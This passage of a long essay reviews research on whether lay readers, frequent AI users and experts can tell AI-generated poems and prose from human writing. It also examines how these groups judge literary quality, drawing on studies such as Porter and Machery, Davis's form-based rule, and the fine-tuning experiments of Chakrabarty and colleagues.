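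*How AI poetry betrays our desire for human connection*, by Bishop, Santilli and colleagues, mentions a New York Times quiz with over 86,000 participants, more than half of whom preferred the AI texts. Other texts might have given a different result, however many people took part, and the same is true of the ten poems that Porter and Machery's readers rated.

In their pilot study, Bishop and colleagues had GPT-4o write three new endings to a Dickinson poem, each following her first stanza. Eight students then tried to pick the real poem from the four versions. Seven chose an imitation, but about six would have done so by guessing at random.

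### Which human poems to include

The choice of human authors also affects the result. The two German studies are unusually easy to compare because they used the same AI-assisted texts and changed only the human ones. Readers were right 59% of the time when the human endings were by living professionals, and 63% when they were by famous authors such as Kafka and Hölderlin. But without the names, these lay readers did not give the famous authors a larger lead in the ratings. For how well written the texts were, the effect size (the average difference divided by how much it varied between readers) was 0.68 for the living professionals and 0.56 for the famous authors.

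The difficulty of the human poems may matter more than their fame. The Czech researchers used modern verse from a literary magazine and nonsense verse by three well-known poets. Readers were right 51.4% of the time on the nonsense stanzas but only 40.2% on the modern ones. The model, the prompt and the readers were the same, so the difference must come from the choice of poems.

The ratings suggest that readers, who judged each stanza on its own, may often have taken an obscure stanza for a machine's work and a clear, rhyming one for a person's. They rated the modern human stanzas only 1.61 for making sense, about the same as the deliberate nonsense (1.71), and rated the AI's continuations of the modern poems 2.49. The AI had also added rhymes to poems that were mostly in free verse. If the researchers had included only nonsense verse, they would have reported that readers do about as well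 as guessing.

The design may have exaggerated the obscurity of the human stanzas. A poet writes a middle stanza to fit what comes before and after, and it may make little sense alone. The AI only had to add something that sounded like a continuation. The study also had only 16 pairs of stanzas, about eight of each kind, so one or two unusual stanzas could account for part of the gap.

The choice of poetic form can hide a model's weaknesses. In the Hebrew workshop, GPT-4 learned to write acceptable free verse, but its teachers could not get it to rhyme and keep metre consistently. They compared its poems with those of contemporary poets, which was reasonable because it had been trained to write in that style. If they had compared them with poems by Haim Nahman Bialik or Nathan Alterman, who wrote in strict forms, readers might have identified GPT-4's poems by their failed rhymes.

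Old language can help readers recognise a poem as human, but it can also lower the ratings they give it. Gunser and colleagues suggest that Hölderlin's eighteenth-century German and elevated style, along with Gernhardt's punchlines, helped their readers recognise human work. They use this to explain why their readers did better than Köbis and Mossink's. These features can explain only part of the difference, because Gunser's readers also beat chance when living writers had supplied the human endings. Chaucer's Middle English may have lowered his ratings in Porter and Machery's test. Translating him into modern English would remove that problem, but the translator would then be partly responsible for what readers liked.

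Readers may also recognise well-known poems. After their second experiment, Köbis and Mossink asked readers to name the poets, and those who named more had also been better at telling the human poems from the AI ones. Obscure poems avoid this problem and are less likely to appear in a model's training data. Biswas and colleagues used the most obscure human poems, taken from social media, literary websites and the poets' private archives. Their 16 readers correctly classified only 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. But 16 readers are too few for a precise estimate, and beating little-known poets is weak evidence of how a model would do against Angelou.

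Length determines how much evidence readers have. Suppose each line gives a small, independent clue to the author, worth a d′ of 0.2. The clues add up with the square root of the number of lines, so the whole poem has

d′ = 0.2 × √(number of lines)

If each line gave an independent clue, a reader comparing pairs of poems would be right about 61% of the time with four lines, 70% with fourteen and 81% with forty. Accuracy would actually rise more slowly, because readers learn little more from a habit that recurs in every line after they have seen it a few times. But it would still rise, so failing to identify the author of a haiku or a single stanza is weak evidence that readers would fail with a long poem. It is also easier to select the best of many short poems, because a person can read dozens of haiku in the time it takes to read one long poem.

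## The signs by which readers guess the author

To guess who wrote a poem, a reader has to notice some feature of it, decide whether that feature suggests a person or a machine, and weigh it against everything else she has noticed. A mistake at any of these steps can make the guess wrong, however much the texts differ. Porter and Machery's readers were right only 46.6% of the time. Yet ChatGPT's poems differed from the poets' in ways that take no literary training to see, as Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out in a reply dated 22 November 2024.

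### A rule based on stanza and rhyme

Davis proposed a rule that uses only a poem's form. A poem counts as ChatGPT's if it is one of these:

- a Shakespearean sonnet, which has three four-line stanzas with alternating rhymes and then a rhyming couplet
- a single couplet
- a poem in four-line stanzas (quatrains) that rhyme AABB or ABAB

Lines with the same letter rhyme, so in AABB the first line rhymes with the second and the third with the fourth. Every other poem counts as human. (The reply has "four-stanza verses", but its tables make clear that he means stanzas of four lines.)

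A reader can classify the next two poems by rhyme alone, without understanding them. One of ChatGPT's imitations of Dorothea Lasky, about the world beneath the sea, has three stanzas of four lines. Every stanza rhymes AABB, with pairs such as "apart" and "heart" or "blue" and "true", so the poem counts as ChatGPT's. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", the poem that readers most often mistook for a machine's, has one stanza of two lines and one of seven. Three lines end with the newspaper's name, but there is no regular rhyme, so the poem counts as human.

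The rule correctly classifies 43 of ChatGPT's 49 poems (87.8%) and 44 of the poets' 50 (88%). Its d′ is about 2.3, compared with −0.17 for the readers. Davis left out the fiftieth poem attributed to ChatGPT because Chaucer wrote it.

The rule misclassifies one poem by Ginsberg and all five of Shakespeare's sonnets as AI-written. ChatGPT's imitations of Shakespeare are also sonnets, so the rule can't separate them from the real ones. Exempting sonnets would correct those five errors but misclassify the five imitations as human. The rule would have been no better than chance for readers who were assigned Shakespeare, but it sorts 92% of the other poems correctly. Most of the AI poems it misses are still in quatrains, including three imitations of Plath and one of Lasky that rhyme only the second and fourth lines.

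Davis wrote the rule after studying these hundred poems, so it fits them well. He also tried it on the 702 poems in M. L. Rosenthal's *Poetry in English*, where it was right 85% of the time. The anthology dates from 1987 and contains no AI poems, so this figure measures only how often the rule recognizes human poems. The rule wrongly assigned the other 105 or so to ChatGPT because of their form. The test doesn't measure how many AI poems from another model or prompt the rule would identify.

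### The rest of Davis's reply

Davis concludes that the study's title wrongly calls the poems indistinguishable, because the texts contained enough information for readers to tell them apart much better than they did.

Three of the imitations copy Chaucer, Byron and Dickinson, and a fourth begins with a famous line of Dickinson's, "A bird came down the walk". Davis quotes the line only for the nonsense that follows it ("felt the world amass").

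Apart from the sonnets, he finds that the imitations loosely match the poets' moods but not their styles. The Whitman poems are celebratory and the Plath poems are pained. All five Eliot poems contain "city" or "cityscape". He compares the imitations to the work of a very untalented poet who had read a one-sentence summary of each author. This is slightly too harsh on the Dickinson poems, since three of them alternate lines of four and three stresses, as she often did.

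Davis also thinks the choice of poets disadvantaged the human side, because most of the ten did not write for a mass audience and their poems are "rather difficult and spiky". He suggests Longfellow, Housman, Kipling or Dorothy Parker might have been better received. He may be right, but several of these poets often wrote in rhymed quatrains, so including them would have made his rule less accurate.

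He finds almost nothing original in ChatGPT's poems, with the possible exception of a tale about a greedy merchant. He does not think it unreasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem, and he notes that readers misjudged unsigned poems long before AI. In an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929, some students dismissed a sonnet by Donne and praised a poem by Alfred Noyes that George Orwell later called "spurious bombast".

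### ChatGPT's habits in verse

The habits behind the rule extend beyond these fifty poems. For *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), Walsh, Preus and Gronski had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 5,760 poems in 24 forms and styles on about 40 subjects, and compared them with about 3,700 poems from the websites of two American poetry organisations. They counted stanzas and rhymes by computer and checked the metre of a sample by hand. Iambic metre, the most common in traditional English verse, alternates unstressed and stressed syllables.

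| | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stanzas with four lines | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29% | 64% | 65% |
| Poems mostly in iambic metre (sample) | just under 40% | almost 74% | around 53% |

Quatrains are four times as common among GPT-3.5's stanzas as among human poets'. GPT-3.5 also uses at least one of a few stock words, such as "embrace", "grace" and "dance", in 87% of its poems, and GPT-4 uses "echo" or "whisper" in 75% of its poems. Both models use "we" and "our" more than human poets do, and "I" less.

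The models often returned to these habits when asked for something else. A limerick has five lines rhymed AABBA, but when Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one on social commentary, it produced five quatrains rhymed AABB. *Bits of Grass* (2023) reports the same problem in imitations of Whitman, who used neither rhyme nor four-line stanzas. Most of the GPT imitations had both, and usually still did after the researchers pointed out the habit and asked the model to avoid it.

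The percentages in the table depend partly on which forms each collection contains. Prose poems, which have no lines to rhyme, make up 12% of the human collection and 4% of the AI one. Walsh and colleagues also noticed that results seemed to change when they named an author in the prompt, as Porter and Machery did. Still, the difference in quatrains is too large for the mix of forms to explain much of it. Davis's count also shows the same pattern in poems whose prompts named authors.

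Newer models still repeat themselves. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated over 1.1 million poems with 16 models that anyone can download. The models had large vocabularies and a wide range of rhymes, but they relied heavily on a few words, opening phrases and rhymes. These habits varied between models, so a reader who had learned which words one model overused might not recognise another's.

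Regular rhyme also becomes a worse clue when the human poets rhyme, which is largely why Shakespeare's sonnets fail Davis's rule. When Biswas and colleagues had a language model classify poems and give reasons, it cited a rigid, predictable rhyme scheme for 37% of the AI poems it identified correctly, but also for 30% of the human poems it mistook for AI.

### Rules of thumb that mislead

A strong clue can leave a group's accuracy near 50% if its members disagree about what the clue means. Suppose every reader of the hundred poems had gone by Davis's three forms, but some took them as signs of a machine and others as signs of a person. The first group would have been right about 88% of the time and the second about 12%. If 45% of readers had belonged to the first group, the overall accuracy would have been

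0.45 × 0.88 + 0.55 × 0.12 ≈ 0.46

which is close to the actual result. Readers may instead have paid little attention to form, and the average can't distinguish between these explanations. Individual scores could, because readers who consistently used the three forms would have got nearly all their ten poems right or nearly all of them wrong.

Readers draw opposite conclusions from the same clue. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), lay readers judged whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by people or by GPT-3, and they were right 50% of the time. Other readers were right 58% of the time with the older GPT-2. The researchers analysed 150 of the readers' explanations for their GPT-3 judgments. Some readers cited spelling mistakes as proof of a human author and others as proof of a machine, and the same happened with formality and clarity.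 Agreement between readers was close to zero.

About 47% of the reasons readers gave concerned form, such as grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. The rest were about what machines can and can't do, and were often out of date. One reader wrote that AI usually has terrible grammar. Another decided that a person must have written a GPT-3 story in which a pirate would rather be at home with his wife and son, because a machine wouldn't understand that. Such beliefs help explain why readers called about two thirds of all the texts human.

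Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new readers one of three kinds of brief training:

| Training | Accuracy, all texts | Accuracy, stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% | 50% |
| Three practice texts with answers and explanations | 55% | 57% |
| Three pairs of texts, one human and one AI, with answers and explanations | 53% | 56% |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement in readers' guesses overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The practice texts also doubled the share of readers' reasons that concerned content, to 50%. The training therefore changed what readers paid attention to more than it improved their guesses.

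In his reply, Davis predicted that readers would score very high if they first saw five poems of each kind, and he doubted that the experiment was worth running. Three practice texts did little to help readers recognize GPT-3's prose, but prose has no clue as visible as rhymed quatrains, so he may still be right about these poems.

Some mistaken beliefs are widely shared. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge self-descriptions of the kind found in job, dating and home-rental profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time. Neither payment for correct answers (51.6%) nor immediate feedback (51.2%) made much difference. But participants agreed with one another more often than chance would produce, so they were not simply guessing. The researchers compared the features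 that made people suspect AI with the features that AI texts really had:

| Feature of the text | Odds that readers judged it AI | Odds that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First-person speech or family topics | Lower | No clear difference |

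Participants interpreted the first two signs correctly but gave repetition far too little weight. They took the next two as evidence for the wrong kind of author, and the last was useless for telling human writing from AI writing. Porter and Machery's readers made a similar mistake, as they seem to have taken their enjoyment of a poem as a sign that a person wrote it.

Jakesch and colleagues tested how well the two valid signs would work alone by having other people mark texts as nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. Labelling a text AI if at least a third of the people who judged it had marked it was correct 58.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that participants could have reached this accuracy by relying only on these signs. That is somewhat optimistic for a reader working alone, because the figure combines the judgments of two or three people per text. The accuracy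 is also modest, so better rules of thumb would not have made these texts easy to identify.

Participants' mistakes were predictable enough that the researchers could train programs on their judgments to pick out AI profiles that people would probably take for human. New participants judged 65.7% of these profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Mentioning family or using the first person can therefore make a text seem "more human than human" without making it a better description of anyone.

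Feedback worked better in a more recent test. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) used several hundred texts by GPT-4o, and readers who learned the right answer after each one improved significantly. They had begun with wrong ideas about how rigid and how readable AI writing is. The results may differ because Jakesch's team had trained their models specifically to write profiles, while GPT-4o's ordinary style may have had more patterns for readers to learn.

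### People who write with ChatGPT

Some people have learned these habits without training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles shorter than about 1,000 words. Each of the five experiments used 30 human articles and 30 AI articles on the same topics, with the titles hidden.

Four people who never used language models, or did not use them for writing, caught 57% of GPT-4o's articles but also wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, a d′ of only 0.13. They were nevertheless confident, at 4.0 on a five-point scale. Five people who often used the models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%, a d′ of about 3.3. Russell and colleagues call these five experts, but their expertise was in editing and in AI writing, not in the subjects of the articles. The same five then judged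 four more sets:

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught (average) | Human articles wrongly flagged (average) | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 60 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 60 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 60 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 59 of 60 |
| o1-pro, told how to avoid detection | 74% | 7% | 60 of 60 |

The well-known result of one error in 300 articles is for the majority vote of five readers. Individually, one of them caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles and then none of those in the last set. This reader had treated contractions and slang as signs of a person, and o1-pro used plenty of both. Another reader relied on a list of words that ChatGPT overuses, and so did worse with Claude's articles.

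The paper's title also makes the finding sound more general than it is. One of the five had stood out in a pilot study. To find the others, the researchers recruited ten more people who often used language models and had worked as writers or editors. Five of the ten passed a short test with difficult articles, and four of those five went on to get at least 90% right on the first set of 60. Six of the ten recruits did not qualify, so the experiment shows only how well some frequent users can do. The first row of the table may also overstate how accurate the five are, because results on those articles were used in the selection. The other rows don't have this problem because the articles were new.

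In their explanations, the five frequent users pointed to particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial". They had also noticed that AI writers often list things in threes and that the people quoted in an AI article tend to talk in the same way. One had noticed that certain names recur. An Emily or a Sarah appears in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The other readers suspected any fancy word, and they expected people to write more grammatically than AI, although the AI articles were more grammatical.

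Coming across a lot of AI text may not teach readers to recognize it. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested 187 people on short texts from social media and blogs and found that they identified the source correctly 57% of the time. People who scored higher on an abstract reasoning test did better, while those who spent more time on smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI texts for human ones. This may be because people who scroll past AI text online rarely find out what wrote it, so they can't connect its patterns with their source as someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft can.

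Nobody in these experiments judged poems, which are much shorter than articles. The first set of articles averaged about 640 words, while ChatGPT's imitation of Lasky has 74. If d′ grows with the square root of length, a d′ of 3.3 on an article of that length would fall to about 1.1 on a poem that short, or about 71% correct. This estimate is rough because verse has clues of its own, but it would still be far above the accuracy of Porter and Machery's readers.

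A search found no repeat of Russell's experiment with models from 2026, and newer tests with poems did not select frequent users of AI. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) reports that readers of Japanese haiku did little better than chance at telling human poems from those of several current models, though some models were moderately detectable. Readers' impressions of a haiku predicted whether they would call it human much better than they predicted whether that guess would be right. Human and AI haiku follow the same form, so a rule like Davis's could not have helped these readers.

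### Which knowledge helps

Literary education seems to help little unless a reader also knows how machines write. In *Who Wrote This Line?*, the four readers with over ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry were right 51.25% of the time, and none exceeded 54%. The humanities students and graduates in *Creating a digital poet* did no better. Russell's five frequent users of AI did far better, although they judged longer texts, in prose. They mostly knew which words, names and sentence patterns the models of 2024 overused. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, as it did for the reader who failed with o1-pro. When a test names a real author, knowing that author's habits also helps, and "Dave" was probably such a clue for the experts on Dennett.

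Some of this knowledge concerns quality. The frequent users mentioned originality in 24% of their explanations, and an article full of stock phrases is worse for it. But they mentioned vocabulary more than twice as often, and a clue such as an expert named Emily doesn't affect an article's quality. Guessing the author therefore depends mainly on familiarity with the habits of particular writers, human or machine, whether or not those habits affect the quality of the text. Someone could apply Davis's rule to poems in a language they don't understand, as long as they could hear the rhymes. The rule would attribute all of Shakespeare's sonnets to ChatGPT, but someone using it would have guessed more accurately than nearly all of Porter and Machery's readers.

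## How expert and lay readers differ in judging quality

In the experiment with unsigned poems that Davis mentions, all the poems were written by people. In *Practical Criticism*, Richards (1929) reported how some four hundred of his Cambridge students commented on thirteen poems without knowing their authors or dates. He handed out four poems at a time, hinted only that they were perhaps a mixed lot, and collected anonymous comments a week later. The students hardly ever recognised an author, and many scorned the poems by John Donne, D. H. Lawrence and Gerard Manley Hopkins.

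Richards's students had more training than the lay readers whom researchers recruit online, and they had a week with the poems, so haste doesn't explain their mistakes well. Richards looked for the causes in how they read, including "stock responses", in which a poem sets off a reaction the reader already had prepared, and "technical presuppositions", such as a fixed idea of how a poem should rhyme. Either could lead someone to prefer a smooth, familiar poem to a strange one, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

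The experiment is flawed as a measurement because Richards decided which poems were good and, unlike the students, knew who had written them. Counting the students' mistakes requires a standard that doesn't depend on one critic. Richards also printed Hopkins's "Spring and Fall" in a faulty version, so some of the complaints about it may have been fair.

### Ninety poems from three sources

Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015), in *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, used the place where a poem appeared as their standard. They collected 90 short contemporary poems, all by people. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a prestigious American magazine, and thirty from small online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The last thirty came from the beginners' section of a poetry forum, and the researchers left out any that a moderator had praised. Lay readers in the United States, recruited on a crowdsourcing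 site, then scored the poems on several criteria from −4 to +4:

| Criterion | *Poetry* | Small magazines | Beginners' forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the poem | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Liking | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
| Willingness to spend time on it | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.46 |
| Author's skill | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Novelty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

On every criterion in the table except novelty, the beginners came first and the professionals last. The pattern held when the researchers added bonuses and test questions to make readers pay attention. The size of the gap is less certain. Another group, who answered the same two questions about quality in a different questionnaire, ranked the three sources in the same order, but the gap was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

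Novelty is the exception here, much as originality was in the poetry test. Lamb and colleagues suspect that lay readers call a poem novel when they find it hard to understand, so a high novelty score may reflect discomfort more than admiration. The preference for ChatGPT over Eliot may have little to do with AI, since lay readers showed a similar preference among these 90 poems, all written by people.

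### Language models as judges of the same poems

In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) had two language models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, evaluate the 90 poems. They based their method on the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1983. In this technique, experts in a field rate works independently, without being given criteria or knowing who made the works. Researchers then average the ratings and check that the experts agree. Panels average about ten judges, and a reliability of 0.7 or more, where 1 is perfect, is considered acceptable.

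The technique assumes that people who know a field can recognise creative work in it even if nobody can define creativity, so the judges must be experts in that particular field. Sawicki and colleagues had no panel of human experts and used only part of the technique. They found that each model gave very consistent answers when asked ten times (reliability of at least 0.9), but one model's consistency does not replace agreement among different judges.

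Each model received 15 poems at a time, five from each source, scored them from 1 to 5, and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers repeated this with 100 different sets, so each poem appeared about 17 times, and then ranked all 90 poems by average position. They compared this ranking with the order expected from publication, in which the poems from *Poetry* fill the first 30 places, those from small magazines the next 30, and the beginners' poems the last 30.

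The measure they used, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With three groups of 30, it has a simple form. Go down the model's list and count 1 for each place that holds a poem from a neighbouring group, and 4 for each place where the poem is two groups out. If the total is D, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − D / 120

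A random order has a D of about 120, which gives a score of zero. Claude's best score was 0.87, for quality. That corresponds to a D of 16, so Claude put at least 74 of the 90 poems in the correct third of its list. GPT-4o's best score was 0.82.

In the abstract of the published version, Sawicki and colleagues compare Claude's 0.87 with 0.38 for the best lay evaluation. These figures measure different things, because the lay readers' 0.38 was for novelty. Their correlation for quality was −0.33, so the gap on the same measure is even wider. Reversing the lay readers' ranking by liking would have given 0.45, which is better than any of their actual scores. The lay readers had noticed a real difference between the groups, but their preferences were the opposite of the editors'.

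Part of Claude's advantage came from the procedure. When it saw one poem at a time and had to name the group, the correlation fell to 0.57, and it put 60% of the poems in the right group. The lay readers saw six poems at a time, not necessarily from all three sources, and did not have to rank 15. Doing so might have changed their judgments somewhat, but it seems unlikely that this alone would reverse their preferences.

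Claude also did best on the easiest part of the task, telling published poems from beginners' poems. With 15 points for the top poem in each set of 15 and one for the last, the poems from *Poetry* averaged 11.65 for quality, those from small magazines 9.06 and the beginners' 3.33. Claude's scores for the two kinds of magazine were much closer, and critics are more likely to disagree about that distinction.

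Claude's answers to two opposite questions suggest that it sorted the poems by something like general merit or prestige instead of judging separate qualities. It was asked how similar each poem was to others it had read, and also how different. The poems from *Poetry* scored highest on both questions, with averages of 11.22 and 10.83, unless the researchers reversed the similarity scores without mentioning it. Lay readers gave the two questions opposite answers, with correlations of −0.37 for typicality and 0.38 for novelty.

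### Publication as a standard of quality

Sawicki and colleagues defend their standard by comparing it with the ranking of scientific papers by journal. An editor at *Poetry* chooses a few poems from a large number, and experienced moderators had declined to praise the beginners' work, so people who know poetry had judged both sets of poems. This makes publication a reasonable guide to the average quality of 30 poems, but a worse guide to any single poem, because a well-known poet can publish a weak one and a beginner can post a good one.

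Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that editors have their own cultural tastes and biases. Editors may also know who sent a poem, in which case their judgment is not blind. If the editors of *Poetry* favour difficult poems, the negative correlation in the lay ratings shows that lay readers do not share this taste. Calling the lay ratings mistaken assumes that the editors' taste is better, which is the point in dispute.

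The poems from *Poetry* could also easily have been in the models' training data, perhaps with the magazine's name attached, because they appeared between November 2013 and April 2014, about ten years before the models that judged them. The published prompt includes a request for the poems' filenames, followed by a format with each poem's author and title. If the files contained authors' names, Claude could have ranked established poets above unknown ones without judging the poems.

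*Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (2024) examined a similar problem in a different task, identifying poetic forms. It checked which poems appeared in popular training data or had been memorised by GPT-4, and concluded that this exposure may have improved performance but that the evidence was inconclusive. Memory could help more with the 90 poems, since a reader can recognise a sonnet by counting lines but cannot find the name of a magazine in the text. Claude's 0.87 therefore shows that it could largely reproduce editors' and moderators' sorting, but not how much it relied on reading the poems to do so. A cleaner test would use unpublished poems with the names removed and compare the model with a panel of poets.

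### Trained writers and lay readers on prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) directly compared how experts and lay readers judged fiction and literary non-fiction, rather than poems. The experts were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

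The experts and 516 college-educated lay readers from Prolific then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI. The experts never judged their own work. Readers judged quality by choosing the better-written passage. To judge style, they also read a passage by the original author and chose which of the pair better captured that author's voice. Nobody was told which passages were AI-written.

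For a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the test was based on. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one passage for the test.

The results come as odds ratios, on which 1 means no preference and higher values favour AI. These ratios are easy to misread. They divide the odds of choosing the AI's passage by the odds of choosing the person's, so if readers choose the AI's with probability p, the ratio is

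OR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore does not mean that readers chose the AI's passage eight times as often. Its square root is about 2.9, which corresponds to choosing the AI 74% of the time. This matches the probability that Chakrabarty and colleagues report, as do the other three figures for the fine-tuned models. The same formula gives the approximate shares for the prompted models:

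| Judges and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Lay readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Lay readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

When asked which passages were better written, experts chose the human passage nearly three times as often as the prompted models' passage, while lay readers leaned towards the AI's. This is the best available reason to suspect that trained judges would have ranked Porter and Machery's poems differently. Their readers' self-reported experience of poetry cannot predict how trained judges would rank the poems. The evidence from experts is only suggestive, however, because the passages they judged were prose.

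After the AI was fine-tuned, the experts came to prefer its writing. Their preference on quality was modest but statistically significant, with a confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%. The experts therefore did not reject machine writing as such, at least when they did not know its source.

The experts also agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did. For quality, Fleiss's kappa among the experts was 0.41 when the AI text came from prompted models and 0.67 when it came from fine-tuned ones. Among the lay readers, it was 0.08 and 0.12. The experts must have been responding to features they could all see, but their agreement does not make them right, since people from similar writing programmes may have learned the same preferences. The lay readers' overall preference for the AI text is an average over people who seldom agreed about a particular pair.

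Clichés seem to be one feature the experts noticed. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram rated as more machine-like, but lay readers were not. In the researchers' statistical model, cliché density accounted for about 16% of this tendency among the experts, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning.

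The experts may have marked down the prompted passages because they found the prose stale, or because they recognised it as machine-written. The researchers did not ask them to guess whether a person or an AI had written each passage, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right. Fine-tuning would have helped the AI in either case, by removing both the clichés and the signs of machine authorship.

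The two comparisons differ in scale as well as fine-tuning. The first used 50 authors and three models, and the second used 30 authors and only GPT-4o. But for 24 of those 30 authors, readers preferred the AI's writing on quality more often after fine-tuning, so the smaller selection of authors probably does not explain the reversal. Lay readers made 21 of the 24 judgments on each pair.

Trained writers imitating other authors wrote the human passages, so the AI was not compared with Atwood's own work. Some of these writers have since won major fellowships or book contracts, so this was not an easy comparison for the AI. But a 450-word imitation written to a set outline is probably not a writer's best work, and a passage that short does not show whether its author could sustain a novel.

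### Few expert judgments of AI poetry

A search found no blind test in which a panel of established poets, editors or critics rated the quality of poems by recent models. The closest tests, *Creating a digital poet* and the Korean comparison, mostly had students judge how human the poems seemed, not how good they were.

According to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, a 2018 test of the program Deepspeare used one expert evaluator and about a thousand crowdworkers. The program's poems did better than the human poems on rhyme and metre but worse on emotion and readability. With only one expert, we cannot tell whether other experts would agree, and Deepspeare is far behind current models.

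The 16 judges in the study by Biswas and colleagues knew English poetry and had some knowledge of AI writing. They tended to rate poems they found clearer as more original (correlation 0.68). Lamb's lay readers associated originality with difficulty, but if this correlation is right, readers who know some poetry do not necessarily do the same. However, the paper gives two incompatible figures for how many human poems the judges attributed to AI, 83% and 57.5%, so its other numbers may also be unreliable.

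Literary scholars have also given opinions on AI poetry knowing that it was by AI. Glaser (2025), in *TrochAIc*, writes that models rhyme incessantly even when asked not to, keep to a limited set of themes, and resemble the uninventive poets of the 1890s. His description of the models' habits is informed, but it cannot show how he would have rated the same poems in a magazine under an unfamiliar name. Richards was in a similar position when he marked his students' comments, because he knew who had written the poems.

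Even a panel of experts might not agree on a ranking. In *Evaluating digital poetry*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2016) had graduate students in experimental digital media judge digital poems using the Consensual Assessment Technique. The students agreed about the best and worst poems but not about the others. A panel judging AI poems might likewise recognise the worst imitations but disagree about those good enough to publish. Researchers increasingly use programs to judge poems instead. In their survey of poetry generation from 2017 to 2025, Koziev and Sinev describe language models as dominant in both writing and evaluating poems.

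The results on prose suggest that experts might reject poems generated from a one-line prompt but accept many more from a model fine-tuned on one poet. Fine-tuning may be harder with poetry, however, because most poets have written much less. Judging by the price Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, the smallest set of books they used had almost a million tokens, and most poets' collected poems are far shorter. Their results did not depend on how much an author had written, but every author they included had written far more than most poets.

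### Rereading and a taste for clear poems

One of the two main interpretations of the disagreement between lay readers and editors is that lay readers miss what makes a difficult poem worth rereading. Lamb and colleagues point out that poems in *Poetry* often allude to other works and imply things without stating them, and that the magazine publishes a discussion guide. On this interpretation, someone who reads such a poem once for a small payment is confused by it, has little chance to work out what it means, and gives it a low rating after only partly understanding it.

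More time may not be enough for lay readers to appreciate a difficult poem. Richards's students had a week, and many still dismissed Donne. If they lacked knowledge of how such poems work, they could have read the sonnet ten times and found the same faults. A test of this view would therefore have to give lay readers some help as well as time, and ask them to rate the difficult poem and the easy one again after several weeks.

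Preferring clear poems can also be seen as a reasonable taste, as Davis allows, since clarity is a virtue in most kinds of writing. Lamb and colleagues warn against treating quality as a single thing, because the public and experts may like opposite qualities.

Experts' preferences may also come partly from how much they read. An editor who sees thousands of submissions will tire of rhymed quatrains and welcome almost anything else, while someone who reads three poems a year has no reason to be tired of them. Similarly, a phrase is a cliché only to someone who has met it many times. The trained writers in the prose experiment may have noticed something real about the passages, but it was how they compared with a great many others. A lay reader could enjoy the same phrase without being mistaken about its effect on her.

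Another experiment by Lamb and colleagues bears on this defence. To test poems that anyone could understand, they chose ten published children's poems, by authors such as Shel Silverstein, and ten amateur poems from a website for family poetry. Lay readers no longer preferred the amateur poems. They scored the published ones slightly higher on most criteria, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed hundreds of poems to confirm them.

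This fits the idea that difficulty caused the reversal. It also weakens the claim that lay readers judge clear poems well. According to the researchers, the amateurs made large mistakes in metre and rhyme, but the readers barely marked them down. However, the sample was small, and the judges were adults rating poems meant for children.

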